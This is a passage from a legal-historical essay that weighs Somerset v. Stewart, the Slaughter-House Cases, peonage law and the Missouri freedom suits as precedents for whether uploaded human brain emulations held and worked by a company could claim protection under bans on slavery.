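# Somerset, Dred Scott, peonage and coolie labor as precedents for protecting uploaded minds

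## Uploads, slavery bans and what a precedent can do

An upload is a running computer emulation of a particular human's brain. Nobody has built one. Even if an upload were conscious, its owner could copy it, pause it and make it work without pay. No statute or judgment settles whether a ban on slavery would prohibit this.

Courts and legislatures have faced similar questions before, always about human beings. In Somerset v. Stewart (1772), an English court considered whether a master could hold an enslaved man by force when no law of the country provided for it. In Dred Scott v. Sandford (1857), the US Supreme Court refused to hear a man's suit for his freedom on the ground that Black Americans could not be citizens. In 1867 Congress passed the Peonage Act, which banned compulsory labor to pay off a debt owed to the master, and federal prosecutors later tried employers under it. Official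 inquiries helped end "coolie labor", the nineteenth-century name, now often offensive, for the work of Indian and Chinese laborers who went overseas under indenture. Employers could often enforce these fixed-term contracts with criminal penalties.

### The claimant

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation as one that produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. A chatbot that only imitates a dead person's writing is therefore not an upload of that person. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

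Scientists are still far from emulating a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of 2025 no method had recorded every spike of every neuron in any organism's brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimated that fruit fly and zebrafish emulations were three to eight years away and a human one probably a few decades. Google and its partners published a map of a male fly's nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. After hobbyists connected the map to video games, Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly, since such a map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or timing.

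Suppose that, decades from now, an insurance company pays a claims handler for the right to scan her brain when she dies. (Present methods of mapping a brain's wiring require slicing it up, so the copy would have no living original.) The company runs the copy on its servers. The copy handles claims all day without pay and asks to stop. An engineer tells a lawyer, who asks a federal court to free it.

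The lawyer's natural tool is habeas corpus, a court order requiring whoever holds a person to produce that person and show a lawful reason for the detention. The upload cannot file the application, but the U.S. Code (*28 U.S.C. § 2242*, 2019) allows one from either the detained person or "by someone acting in his behalf", whom lawyers call a next friend. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in Whitmore v. Arkansas (1990), the next friend does not become a party to the case, which remains the detained person's. The next friend must show that the detained person cannot litigate alone because of mental incapacity, lack of access to court or a similar reason. The Court also suggested, without quite holding, that a next friend must be truly dedicated to the person's best interests and perhaps have some significant relationship with them.

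An upload on a company server lacks access to court about as completely as anyone could. The other requirements for a next friend are harder to meet. The lawyer may never have exchanged a word with the upload, and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, treated whether a complete stranger to the prisoner can be a next friend at all as an important question in a military detainee's case. Whitmore lost because the condemned man he wanted to help had knowingly and voluntarily given up his appeal. A company that can run many copies of an upload could look for one that says it is content and present that copy to the court.

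All of this also assumes that whoever is detained is a person, and whether an upload is one is in dispute. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. A corporation qualifies, and some humans in the past did not. In *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities*, Muzyka (2014) raised the question of whether uploads qualify, but no court has had occasion to answer it.

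### The wording of the bans

The states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution in December 1865. The first of its two sections reads, "Neither slavery nor involuntary servitude, except as a punishment for crime whereof the party ..." The second gives Congress "power to enforce this article by appropriate legislation".

The Constitution Annotated's *Thirteenth Amendment* (2022), an official commentary, says that the ban on slavery took effect without further legislation and, unlike the rest of the Constitution, applies directly to private individuals as well as governments. Both points help the upload's lawyer, because there is no upload statute to rely on and the opponent is a company.

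The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude without using the word "person" or specifying who can be subject to them. Senator Charles Sumner had proposed a version under which "no person can hold another as a slave", but Congress chose a formula from the 1787 ordinance for the Northwest Territory. The Heritage Foundation's *The Thirteenth Amendment* reports that Sumner objected to the 1787 wording because it seemed to allow slavery as a punishment, while Senator Jacob Howard defended it as language that judges and the public already understood. The choice of wording is weak evidence that the ban extends beyond humans, because the dispute was about convicts and nobody in it had any reason to ask whether a slave had to be human.

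The 1926 Slavery Convention, as reproduced in the United Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1955), defines slavery as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Allain points out in *Slavery Convention* that a supplementary treaty of 1956 and the 1998 Statute of the International Criminal Court use substantially the same definition. The definition uses the word "person" without defining it. The insurance company exercises the powers of an owner, since it can copy, sell or delete the upload, but it would answer that it exercises them over a file rather than a person.

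So neither text settles the matter, and pointing this out is no longer eccentric. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, ends its guide to the amendment with a list of open questions, including whether the amendment covers animals and whether artificial intelligence will force a rethinking of who counts as an "enslaved person".

### Two passages from 1873

In 1869 Louisiana gave one company the exclusive right to run slaughterhouses in and around New Orleans for twenty-five years. Other butchers had to work on its premises and pay its fees. They sued, arguing among other things that the monopoly put them in involuntary servitude. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in the *Slaughter-House Cases*. Justice Samuel Miller's majority opinion was the Court's first extended reading of the Thirteenth Amendment, and both sides in a case about uploads would quote it.

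An upload's lawyer would cite page 72 of the official report of the Slaughter-House Cases. Justice Miller wrote there that Congress had only African slavery in mind when it proposed the Thirteenth Amendment, but that the amendment "forbids any other kind of slavery, now or hereafter". He gave Mexican peonage and Chinese coolie labor as examples, and wrote that if either grew into slavery on American soil, the amendment "may safely be trusted to make it void".

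The company's lawyer would cite an earlier passage, on page 69, where Miller wrote that the drafters must have meant a personal servitude because they used the word "involuntary", "which can only apply to human beings".

Both passages are weaker in context than when quoted alone. On page 72, Miller was answering a question about race. He conceded that people other than the formerly enslaved could share in the protection, and his two examples are both groups of human beings. "Hereafter" also modifies kinds of slavery, which are not obviously the same as kinds of slave. The upload's lawyer can reply that Miller distinguished kinds of slavery partly by who was enslaved, and that he asked later courts to consider the evil the amendments were meant to remedy. That is a fair argument, but it relies heavily on the word "hereafter".

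As for page 69, the contrast Miller drew there was between people and land. In property law a "servitude" is a burden on a piece of ground, such as a neighbor's right of way, and he was brushing aside what he called a "microscopic search" for that meaning in the amendment. Land has no will, so nothing can happen to it involuntarily. He had no need to consider a mind that was not a human being's, and no such claimant was before him. On that point the sentence is a remark in passing, which later courts may follow or leave. (The same discount applies to page 72, since no peon or Chinese laborer was a party either.)

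Still, the plain words favor the company. On the same page Miller described the amendment as a declaration of the freedom "of all the human race", and a federal court has since relied on the "human beings" sentence in dismissing a suit brought on behalf of captive orcas. Unlike an orca, the upload can reply that it is a working copy of a human brain, with whatever will the original had, and that "involuntary" gets its meaning from the presence of a will. Whether that makes it a human being depends on whether the phrase means an organism or a mind, and nobody in 1873 had a reason to choose between them.

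Some writers on digital minds also quote Justice Stephen Field's dissent in the case, on page 90 of the official report, but present it as the Court's view. Field, who thought the butchers should win, wrote that "involuntary servitude" includes "serfage, vassalage, villenage, peonage" (the first three are forms of feudal bondage) and every other kind of compulsory service for someone else's benefit or pleasure. A dissent is not binding, and this one helps uploads less than the breadth of that list suggests, because Field went on to write that abolition was meant to make a freeman of "every one born in this country", and an upload is not born.

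The majority opinion, by contrast, officially remains binding, as Teaching American History's *The Slaughterhouse Cases* notes, even though many scholars reject it. They object to Miller's narrow reading of the Fourteenth Amendment, the 1868 amendment on citizenship and equal protection. Their objection largely doesn't affect what he wrote about slavery.

### Authority, argument and evidence

A higher court's past decision binds lower courts in the same system when the same point comes up. A decision can also persuade, as when a judge adopts the reasoning of a foreign or defunct court because the reasoning is good. Disgraced and admired decisions are equally useful as evidence of how institutions behave when a group whose status is disputed asks them for protection, including who got a hearing, what changed officials' minds, and how long the process took.

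Peonage is the only one of the four episodes that offers binding authority. The National Constitution Center treats the 1867 act as current law, the Constitution Annotated lists its successors in today's federal code, and the Supreme Court's rulings on these laws bind every other court in the country. But those rulings govern which ways of extracting labor are illegal. The workers in those cases were all human, and nobody argued that the law of servitude could not apply to beings like them. An upload could use the peonage cases only after establishing on other grounds that this law can apply to uploads.

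An American court could find Somerset persuasive but would not be bound by it, because it is an English judgment from 1772. Even in England, the case concerned a living man whose master wanted to ship him abroad. Its reasoning could still extend to uploaded minds, because the principle that no one may hold another by force unless a law provides for it does not obviously depend on what the captive is made of.

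Dred Scott no longer has any legal authority, because the Fourteenth Amendment overturned it by granting citizenship to all persons "born or naturalized in the United States" and subject to its jurisdiction. The decision remains useful as historical evidence and as a warning. An upload appears to be neither born nor naturalized, so a court that wanted to exclude one could reach a similar result without citing the case.

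Coolie labor ended mainly through commissions of inquiry, legislation and government decisions, so there is no leading judgment for a court to follow. Its history is useful as evidence, especially of how officials came to see bondage in labor performed under a signed contract. That evidence might help a legislature drafting a law on uploads more than it would help a judge.

### Hearing, status, treatment

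The insurance company's upload would have to show that a court may hear its case, that it has a status the law protects, and that the law forbids what the company does to it. A claimant can succeed on one of these points and fail on the next, and arguments from history often mistakenly treat success on one as success on all three.

Corporations show that the law can give an entity access to court without treating it as a citizen for other purposes. In his Slaughter-House dissent, Field recalled that federal courts treat a corporation as representing citizens of its home state, so that it can sue and be sued in federal court. Yet the U.S. Supreme Court had held that a corporation is not a citizen under the Constitution's clause on citizens' privileges and immunities. An upload might likewise be allowed into court for one purpose and gain no other rights.

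Being treated like a slave does not prove that an upload is one, either. In the Civil Rights Cases of 1883, as the Constitution Annotated summarizes them, the Supreme Court listed the "badges and incidents" of slavery: compulsory service for another's benefit, restrictions on movement, inability to own property or make contracts, and incapacity to have standing in court or testify against a white person. The upload works for the company, cannot leave its servers, owns nothing and cannot sue, but the same is true of the company's payroll software, which nobody considers a slave. The list describes what slavery does to someone the law already recognizes as capable of suffering it.

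Even a claimant whom everyone accepts as human can lose a claim of involuntary servitude. The Supreme Court has upheld compulsory military service, compulsory road work and federal laws that held sailors to their contracts. In 1988, in United States v. Kozminski, it limited "involuntary servitude" in the criminal statutes before it to labor compelled by physical force, legal process or threats of either, excluding psychological pressure. Congress responded in 2000 with a wider definition that includes nonviolent coercion.

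It isn't clear what would count as physical force against an upload. The company can pause it, restore it to yesterday's state or threaten to delete it. Threatening deletion is a threat to kill if the upload has a life to lose; otherwise, deletion is only a way of managing stored data. How the law should judge this treatment therefore depends on the upload's status, and the four episodes help least with that question because the people seeking protection in each were human beings, however the law classified them at the time.

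## The Somerset judgment of 1772 and the need for a law that permits slavery

The lawyers in James Somerset's case disagreed about whether English law gave anyone the power to hold him, but none denied that he was a human being. *Somerset's Case and Its Antecedents in Imperial Perspective* (Van Cleve, 2006) gives the background. Slave traders shipped Somerset from Africa to America in 1749, and Charles Stewart, a Scottish merchant in Norfolk, Virginia, bought him. In 1769 Stewart took him to England. Two years later Somerset left and refused to come back. Stewart had him caught and chained aboard the *Ann and Mary*, a ship in the Thames, to be sold in Jamaica.

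Somerset's godparents applied for habeas corpus on his behalf, acting as the kind of next friend that the insurance company's upload lacks. On November 28, 1771, Lord Mansfield, chief justice of the Court of King's Bench, ordered the ship's captain, John Knowles, to produce Somerset and explain the detention.

The court ruled on Knowles's written answer, called a return, which Capel Lofft's printed report, *Somerset v. Stewart*, summarizes. Knowles stated that there were slaves in Africa, and that the laws of Virginia and Jamaica authorized the trade in them and treated them as goods. He said that Stewart had bought Somerset, had never freed him, and had come to England on business, intending to return. Somerset had left Stewart's service without permission, and Stewart had then handed him to Knowles to hold until the ship sailed. Courts of the time generally had to accept the facts in a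 return, so only the law remained in dispute.

Both sides knew it was a test case. Somerset's five lawyers worked without pay, and West Indian slaveholders financed the defense.

### The lawyers' arguments

Francis Hargrave, a junior barrister who made his name in the case, argued that villeinage was the only kind of slavery England had ever had. This hereditary feudal bondage had died out, and nobody could start a new line of villeins, because a lord who claimed a villein had to show that the bondage went back beyond memory. If any other kind of slavery had existed in England, Hargrave said, the law books would contain remedies for masters, and they contained none.

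Stewart's right therefore came entirely from American law. In England it could rest only on a supposed contract to go back, and Hargrave denied that English law would enforce a contract giving one man despotic power over another. He also argued from fairness that Somerset was liable to all the penalties of England's laws and therefore had "a right to their protection".

His colleague Alleyne, apparently a young West Indian, told the court, "Slavery is not a natural, 'tis a municipal relation". "Municipal" then referred to the law of a particular state. Alleyne argued that such a relation lapses when the parties move to a country without the regulations that created it. The judges approved the distinction, and Mansfield illustrated it with marriage. A properly solemnized marriage was valid everywhere, but the power it gave over children varied by country.

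James Wallace, arguing for Stewart, presumed the opposite, that whatever the law does not forbid is allowed. He said traders bought slaves in the West Indies "not because of positive law, but there being no law against it". Positive law is law laid down by a legislature or settled by recognized custom. England had no law against slavery either, and nobody had tried to show that it did. Under Wallace's presumption, the legal silence Hargrave relied on supports the master instead.

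John Dunning, whom many thought the best lawyer of the day, made a narrower argument, asking only for Somerset's continued service. He declined to defend a right to kill Somerset or to sell his descendants, and said that nothing of the kind was at stake "unless Captain Knowles, or Mr. Stewart, have killed or eat him". English law already enforced many kinds of service without the servant's consent. Magistrates compelled idle people to work, parishes bound out poor children as apprentices, and the army kept men for as long as the public needed them. Parliament supported such relations however they had begun. Dunning asked the court to place Somerset "amongst those servants which he most resembles in condition" and to hold him to service for life.

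Serjeant Davy, closing for Somerset, answered that special English statutes provided for the compelled servants and apprentices Dunning had cited, and that an apprenticeship imposed in France would bind nobody in England. This was the better argument, because all of Dunning's examples had a basis in English law that Stewart's claim lacked. Less admirably, Davy also complained that 14,000 or 15,000 Black residents were a burden on a small island and might become "a nation of enemies in the heart of a State".

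### Mansfield's reluctance

Mansfield did not want to decide the case. When the arguments closed in May 1772, he told Stewart that freeing Somerset would end it. He told the merchants that if they thought the question commercially important, applying to Parliament was the best and perhaps the only way to settle it for the future.

Mansfield also said that releasing 14,000 or 15,000 people at once was "much disagreeable in the effects it threatens". At £50 a head, their owners would lose more than £700,000. He asked what would become of the freed people's wages and their right to live in a parish, and how many of them would sue their masters for past coercion. The figure of 14,000 or 15,000 came from Dunning and may have been far too high. Historians' estimates of the whole Black population of England in 1772 range from 3,000 to 15,000, and not all of them were slaves.

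Mansfield said that if the parties insisted on a judgment, justice would be done whatever the consequence. The slaveholders went to Parliament within days, and the House of Commons dismissed their motion on procedural grounds. According to Van Cleve, they may not have pressed hard because they expected to win in court.

### The reasoning, step by step

On June 22 Mansfield gave a judgment of about two hundred words. He began by reducing the case to whether the cause stated in the return was sufficient. If it was, Somerset would go back to the captain; if not, he would go free. Somerset did not have to prove anything about his own status, because the man holding him had to justify the detention.

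Mansfield then considered whether the master had lawfully seized a servant who had left him and kept him for sale abroad. "So high an act of dominion" had to be backed by the law of the country where it took place, England. Virginia's law could not justify it. Nor could any general law of master and slave, since masters' powers had differed greatly from country to country.

Mansfield then said that slavery could not be introduced for any reasons "moral or political". It was "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law". He counted old custom as positive law, and thought it kept its force long after everyone had forgotten the reasons for it.

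Mansfield discharged Somerset because he could not say that English law "allowed or approved" this case. He treated the absence of permission as enough, without saying that English law prohibited slavery. This was Hargrave's presumption and the reverse of Wallace's.

Somerset would have gone free even without the remark that slavery is odious. His seizure needed authorization under English law and had none, which was enough to decide the case. Yet most of the later argument about the judgment, and most of its interest for uploads, concerns that remark.

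### What the court held

According to Wiecek (1974), the Somerset case technically settled two narrow points: a master could not seize a slave and remove him from the country against his will, and a slave could obtain habeas corpus to prevent it. The case nevertheless quickly acquired a reputation for having abolished slavery in England.

Van Cleve accepts that Mansfield did not mean to free anyone else, and calls the condition that remained "near slavery". Earlier English judges had refused to treat people as mere chattels in England but had let masters sue anyone who deprived them of a "slavish servant". Masters could buy and sell such servants and work them for life without wages, but could not maim them with impunity as they could in Virginia. Somerset's lawyers asked Mansfield to say that arrival in England ended this condition, but he did not.

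Van Cleve makes the more ambitious claim that Mansfield deliberately made slavery across the empire depend on positive law. Earlier judges had argued about slavery as a matter of common law, the body of rules that courts develop themselves. Mansfield relied on positive law instead, and he spoke of slavery in general when he could have confined himself to England. This spared him from declaring colonial slavery either lawful or unlawful, but it also left the planters with property that existed only where some local law supported it and that a legislature could take away. Van Cleve finds a model in Harrison v. Evans, a 1767 case about religious dissenters in which Mansfield had argued that persecution for conscience "can only stand upon positive law".

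Replying to Van Cleve in *Nothing But Liberty* (2006), Daniel Hulsebosch agreed that the case belongs in imperial history and that servitude in England survived it, but disputed how far its reach extended. Two points in his notes count against the imperial reading: English common law courts had no jurisdiction inside the colonies, and the Privy Council, which could strike down colonial laws repugnant to English law, never used that power against slavery. He also cites the American judge Joseph Story, who thought that slavery had "crept in" to the colonies by universal custom. If custom counts as positive law, the colonies met Mansfield's requirement, and his test threatened them less than Van Cleve supposes.

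Van Cleve is convincing about what Mansfield left unchanged in England. His account of what Mansfield intended for Jamaica and Virginia is less convincing, because much of it rests on the inference that a judge as able as Mansfield must have been vague on purpose.

The wording of the judgment is also uncertain. Several newspapers reported that Mansfield had written it down, but nobody has found the manuscript. The legal historian James Oldham compared five versions, and about a dozen newspapers printed others. Wiecek treats Lofft's version as canonical. Van Cleve prefers a detailed newspaper account, in which Mansfield said that "courts of justice" could not now introduce slavery by reasoning from natural or political principles. In a manuscript report that Oldham favors, Mansfield said that slavery can never rest on such principles. Lofft can be careless. He writes on the first page that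 Stewart owned Somerset in Virginia, and on the last that Stewart bought him in Jamaica. In one paragraph he runs the judge's comments into counsel's, so Van Cleve attributes to Wallace a remark about slaves crossing out of Virginia that Hulsebosch appears to attribute to Mansfield.

The newspaper version is about judges, and it may be the more useful version for an upload. A modern court could adopt it without any theory of where slavery comes from. The court would only have to refuse to create a new form of bondage by inference.

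### France, Scotland and Charlotte Howe

Hargrave had also told the court about France's centuries-old free-soil rule. Under such a rule, a slave who enters a territory whose law does not provide for slavery becomes free, or can no longer be held by force. *Free Soil in the Atlantic World*, a collection of essays, traces the principle from medieval Toulouse to the nineteenth-century borderlands of Brazil and Paraguay. By the eighteenth century, European governments were increasingly using it to distinguish the home country and its liberties from their slaveholding colonies.

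The French crown had also made exceptions to the rule. An edict of 1716 let masters bring slaves to France under certain conditions, but the high court of Paris refused to register it. Hargrave described a man who tried to leave his master after ten years in France, sued from the prison where his master had put him, and won his freedom in 1759. The reply in King's Bench was that the man had won only because nobody had registered him at the port, as the edict required.

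The French free-soil rule changed a captive's status when the captive crossed the border. Mansfield instead required the captor to show legal authority and did not address status. An upload that starts running on the server where it works has crossed no border, so neither the French rule nor Alleyne's argument about relations that lapse in transit would help it much, whereas Mansfield's requirement does not depend on a journey.

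Scottish judges went further than Mansfield had. Joseph Knight, whom John Wedderburn had brought from Jamaica, won before the sheriff at Perth. The sheriff found slavery inconsistent with the principles of Scots law and rejected Wedderburn's claim to "perpetual Service" (Oxford African American Studies Center, *Joseph Knight*), which is close to what Dunning had asked for in London. Wedderburn appealed, and on January 15, 1778, the Court of Session in Edinburgh upheld the sheriff, by ten votes to four according to the plaque described in The Edinburgh Reporter's *Eighteenth century case of Knight v Wedderburn commemorated at Court of Session* (2022). The judges ruled that the power Wedderburn claimed under Jamaican law, "being unjust, could not be supported in this country to any extent" (National Records of Scotland, *The Joseph Knight case*).

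Knight v. Wedderburn rejected the master's power over the enslaved man "to any extent", including any right to his service, because it was unjust. The English judgment in Somerset did not go that far. Knight is the more generous precedent for an upload, but it also depends more on the judges' moral view of the claimant. A court unsure whether an upload can suffer injustice could still ask the company, as Mansfield would, what law gives it authority over the upload.

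A 1785 case shows how little the narrower approach could help. Kaufmann (2008), in *English Common Law, Slavery and*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the case of Charlotte Howe, a Black woman whom a Captain Howe had brought to England as a slave. She applied to the parish of Thames Ditton for poor relief, which required a legal settlement there. Mansfield ruled against her, saying that Somerset had decided only that a master could not force a slave out of the country. He added that the legislators who wrote the Poor Laws had never thought of slaves. According to a manuscript report that Van Cleve discovered, the lawyers on both sides accepted that she had been a slave or an involuntary servant in England.

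No master could ship Howe to Jamaica, and no parish had to feed her. Somerset denied the master power because Parliament had passed no law granting it, and Howe's claim to parish support failed for the same reason. The two rulings are consistent if one thinks that power over a person and a share of public money both need a statute, but together they left her with very little.

### The company's return

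Suppose the insurance company answers a writ of habeas corpus as Knowles did. It states that it paid for the scan, owns the resulting file and the servers, and means to keep running, pausing and copying the file as its business requires. Under Mansfield's approach, the judge asks whether that is a sufficient cause. Pausing or deleting a conscious being at will is surely as high an act of dominion as putting a man on a ship.

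The company would argue that it already has the positive law it needs. Copyright is statutory, and the rules on owning machines are well settled. Both apply where the servers are located, whereas Stewart had to rely on the law of Virginia.

Copyright lets its owner stop other people from copying a work, but it gives no right to anyone's labor. A scan that only records what was in a brain may not even count as an original work. Owning the server is a stronger basis for controlling an uploaded mind, since an owner normally has the right to switch it off, but owning a ship did not entitle Captain Knowles to keep Somerset on it.

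By 1772 many provisions of English law treated enslaved people as goods. A 1698 statute dealt with them in a list of import duties on merchandise, and a 1732 statute let creditors seize them in the colonies to recover debts. The Crown's lawyers had classed them as goods under the shipping laws since 1677. Stewart's side argued that such statutes authorized slavery in England, but Van Cleve points out that Mansfield's judgment necessarily rejected this argument. A law can assume that somebody owns a thing, and provide for taxing, mortgaging or insuring it, without giving anyone the power to hold a person by force. By the same reasoning, software property law would not authorize the enslavement of uploaded minds.

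The parallel is weak in one respect, because Hargrave could dismiss the slave-trade statutes as applying only to the plantations, and an upload's lawyer could not dismiss copyright that way in a country where it applies to every program. The lawyer would have to rely on Mansfield's remark that slavery is odious, and argue that general words are not enough because a legislature must expressly permit something so grave.

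The company's better reply is that nobody needs a special statute to own a horse or a spreadsheet. Mansfield required positive law because the thing held was a man, which he could take for granted because earlier judges had fought over it. In Butts v. Penny (1677), the court had allowed a suit over Black people as merchandise, partly because they were "infidels". Kaufmann explains that around 1700 Chief Justice Holt refused such suits on the ground that the common law did not regard Black people as different from anyone else. No judge has yet made a similar ruling for uploads. Until one does, the company can argue that it holds software under software law and that Mansfield's requirement does not apply.

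The main limit of the positive-law argument is that it cannot establish that the captive is someone whose detention needs a reason, though it is strong once a court accepts this. The closest precedent on this point is a 1771 trial in which Mansfield presumed that a man named Thomas Lewis was free unless his supposed owner proved otherwise. A judge could extend that presumption to cases of doubt about what the captive is, but this would be a substantial step, since the only doubt about Lewis was whether someone owned him.

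Lawyers for uploads also cannot yet use Hargrave's argument from penalties, one of the best made for Somerset. If an upload committed fraud while handling claims, prosecutors would charge the company or its staff, not the upload. The argument would become available if a legislature made uploads answerable for their own crimes.

The company also has a contract, signed by the claims handler. Stewart never pleaded one. Mansfield noted that Stewart "advances no claim on contract" and rested his whole case on a right to Somerset as a slave. Somerset's lawyers nevertheless argued against slavery by contract. Alleyne denied that anyone could sign away all the rights of himself and his descendants, and Hargrave added that if such a contract could not bind parents, it certainly could not bind children. The upload's position is odder than a child's, because it remembers signing. But the handler sold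 a scan, and the upload has agreed to nothing since it began to exist.

A legislature could undo even a complete victory on these lines, as Parliament could have reversed Somerset by passing the statute the merchants wanted. In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment would prevent that if it covers uploads. Custom is also a danger. Van Cleve thinks Mansfield required any supporting custom to be ancient and read it strictly, but colonial slavery had grown up through usage that few people questioned in time. If companies run uploads for fifty years before anyone applies for a writ, they will have a better claim to settled custom than in the first year.

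Somerset could walk out of the courtroom once he was freed, but a freed upload would still need a machine, electricity and someone to maintain both. A company ordered to stop detaining an upload might comply by turning it off. Mansfield asked how the freed people would live and left the question to others. Thirteen years later, his court held that Charlotte Howe, who had been brought to England as a slave, was not entitled to parish poor relief because she had never been hired.

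### Selling what one may not hold

In May, before ruling for Somerset, Mansfield said, "Contract for sale of a slave is good here," meaning that the law would enforce the agreed price. He said Somerset's case was different because "the person of the slave himself is immediately the object of enquiry".

The distinction between enforcing a slave sale and allowing someone to be held as a slave in England is legally coherent, though perhaps partly hypocritical. In a dispute over a sale, the court decides what the buyer and seller owe each other. The enslaved person is absent and may be in Jamaica, where the law allows slavery. In habeas corpus, the captive stands before the judge, who decides whether holding that person in England is lawful. Holt had drawn much the same line. He refused to enforce the price of a slave when the papers placed both the sale and the slave in London, then advised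 the seller to write that the slave was in Virginia.

So the slave trade continued. In 1783, as Kaufmann relates, the owners of the slave ship Zong claimed on their insurance for 132 people whom the crew had thrown overboard. A jury treated the victims as property and told the insurers to pay. The insurers appealed, and no record of the second case survives.

A court could treat uploads in the same way. It could free one upload from a server and still make a buyer pay for a hundred others running abroad. Tax offices could keep counting uploads as assets, and banks could keep lending against them. A ruling on detention would not by itself change any of this, although it would lower the price of uploads, since buyers pay less for property they can hold only in some places. Mansfield admitted that it was extremely difficult to adopt the relation of master and slave "without adopting it in all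 its consequences", yet the law after his judgment still adopted some of them.

### How much one judgment can show

Hulsebosch (2007), in *Somerset's Case at the Bar*, warns against reading "the whole history of liberation" into one decision whose participants could not see the future. The case is also a poor guide to what usually happened, because it is famous for reaching judgment and for the captive's victory. Mansfield said he had known five or six similar cases in which the parties had come to terms, and he urged Stewart to do the same. He had earlier granted several writs that delivered Black people to masters who claimed them as property.

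The Somerset judgment shows that a cautious judge who dreaded the consequences, and had estimated their cost, could still free a man because no law allowed his captor to hold him. The judgment's effects are much less clear. In 1774 the magistrate John Wilkes took it to mean emancipation, discharged a slave and advised him to sue for fourteen years' wages, but masters were still taking people out of England by force as late as 1823. Parliament abolished slavery in the empire by statute in 1833. American courts cited the judgment for most of a century, and lawyers for captive animals cite it now. Scholars still disagree about what it did. The essays in *Somerset v. Steuart* (Mason and Waldstreicher, 2026), published this November, connect it with the colonists' estrangement from Britain and with both the proslavery and the antislavery movements in the United States.

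An upload's lawyer should expect the company to know the Somerset case too. Stewart could have ended it at any time by freeing Somerset, as Mansfield advised, but he continued because the slaveholders paying his lawyers wanted a ruling. A company that would lose more from a precedent than from freeing one upload would probably settle.

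## Freedom suits and what happened when people were moved back

Lord Mansfield never had to decide what James Somerset's status would have been if he had returned to Virginia, but Missouri courts faced that kind of question for decades. Missouri allowed slavery, neighboring Illinois prohibited it, and slaveholders took people across the Mississippi and back. Many of those people then brought freedom suits, in which someone held as a slave asked a court to declare them free.

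### How a freedom suit worked

A Missouri territorial statute of 1807 let anyone held in wrongful servitude sue for freedom. According to the Missouri State Archives' *Before Dred Scott*, it became part of state law in 1824 and stayed in force until after the Civil War. The plaintiff first petitioned the circuit court for permission to sue. If the judge agreed, the plaintiff sued the supposed owner for trespass, assault and false imprisonment, as a free person might sue anyone who had locked them up. Twitty's (2016) book, also titled *Before Dred Scott*, describes these as technical terms for seeking freedom. The archives' account says plaintiffs had to prove physical abuse, but the state's supreme court, in its leading case, treated ill treatment only as a reason to increase the damages.

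The supposed owner could answer that the plaintiff was a slave, and a jury then decided. As in Somerset's case, the captor used slavery to justify what would otherwise be a wrong. But Missouri put the burden of proof on the captive. In Chouteau v. Pierre (1845), which Gelobter describes in *Contrasting Legal Perspectives on the Necessity of Positive Law to Sustain Slavery*, the state's supreme court read the statute as requiring the plaintiff to prove a right to freedom.

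The statute helped people get a hearing before anyone had settled their status, which is still a difficulty for uploads. When a woman named Winny sued in 1819, the court could let her argue that she was free without first deciding whether she was. The summons in *Winney a free blackwoman* already described her as "a free woman held in slavery", about three years before a jury agreed.

A legislature could pass a similar law for uploads, with a petition, a judge's permission and then a trial on status. The hard part would be deciding what the petition must contain. A Missouri petitioner could name places and dates that witnesses might confirm, but there is no agreed list of facts that would make an upload's claim to be conscious plausible enough for a trial.

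### How many sued and how many won

Published counts of the St. Louis suits differ, mostly because they count different things. The legal journalist Ambrogi reported nearly 300 suits between 1814 and 1860. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the legal historian Lea VanderVelde's book on the suits, reported 300 court files but only 239 litigants, which suggests that some people sued more than once. *The Freedom Suits*, an online history, says that more than 300 enslaved people sued. That figure may include children whose parents sued for them, as Winny did for hers.

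VanderVelde found that more than 100 of the 239 litigants (at least 42 percent) won. PBS's *This new memorial honors the hundreds of enslaved Missourians* put the share at nearly a third. Both figures probably reflect about a hundred wins, with PBS's source using a larger total of about 300. Either way, people held as slaves in a slave state won about a third or more of their cases before white judges and juries of white, property-owning men. They had court-appointed lawyers.

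According to *The Freedom Suits*, most plaintiffs argued that they or their mothers had lived on free soil. Some relied on a will, a promise of freedom or a contract to buy themselves. A few claimed descent from Native American women whom Spanish law had protected from slavery.

### Once free, always free

In the 1790s, Phebe Whitesides and her husband took Winny from Carolina to Illinois, kept her there as a slave for three or four years, and then moved with her to Missouri. Illinois was part of the Northwest Territory, where the 1787 ordinance banned slavery. Winny's freedom suit reached the Supreme Court of Missouri, which set the rule later called "once free, always free" in *Winny v. Whitesides* (1824).

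Whitesides's lawyers argued that the ordinance did not declare anyone free. Even if Winny had become free in Illinois, they said, her owner's right revived in Missouri unless she had already won her freedom in an Illinois court. They compared her to a horse that a traveler loses under a foreign country's law and may take back if he later finds it in his own country.

Judge George Tompkins rejected all of this. He quoted the Dutch jurist Ulrik Huber, who had written that personal rights acquired under the law of one place "accompany the person wherever he goes". It did not matter that Winny had never sued in Illinois, because a court judgment could be evidence of her freedom but could not create it. Tompkins held that an owner freed a slave by living with the slave in the territory long enough to show that he meant to make it home for both of them, but not by merely traveling through. The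 court also upheld more than token damages, measured by the value of Winny's labor.

These rulings matter to uploads partly because they applied nearly the same words as the Thirteenth Amendment. Missouri's judges held that a bare statement that slavery shall not exist in a place was enough, without a further statute, to free people whose owners settled them there. But as in Somerset's case, nobody doubted that the captive was human. Tompkins called slaves "a miserable portion of the human race".

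Owners kept testing the rule's limits, as in *Rachael v. Walker* (1836), a case in the Supreme Court of Missouri. Stockton, an army officer living at Fort Snelling, in free territory, had sent to St. Louis for a slave named Rachael. He held her at the fort for about a year and at Prairie du Chien for more than two, then sold her in St. Louis. The man who later claimed her argued that Stockton had no choice about where he lived because the army had sent him there.

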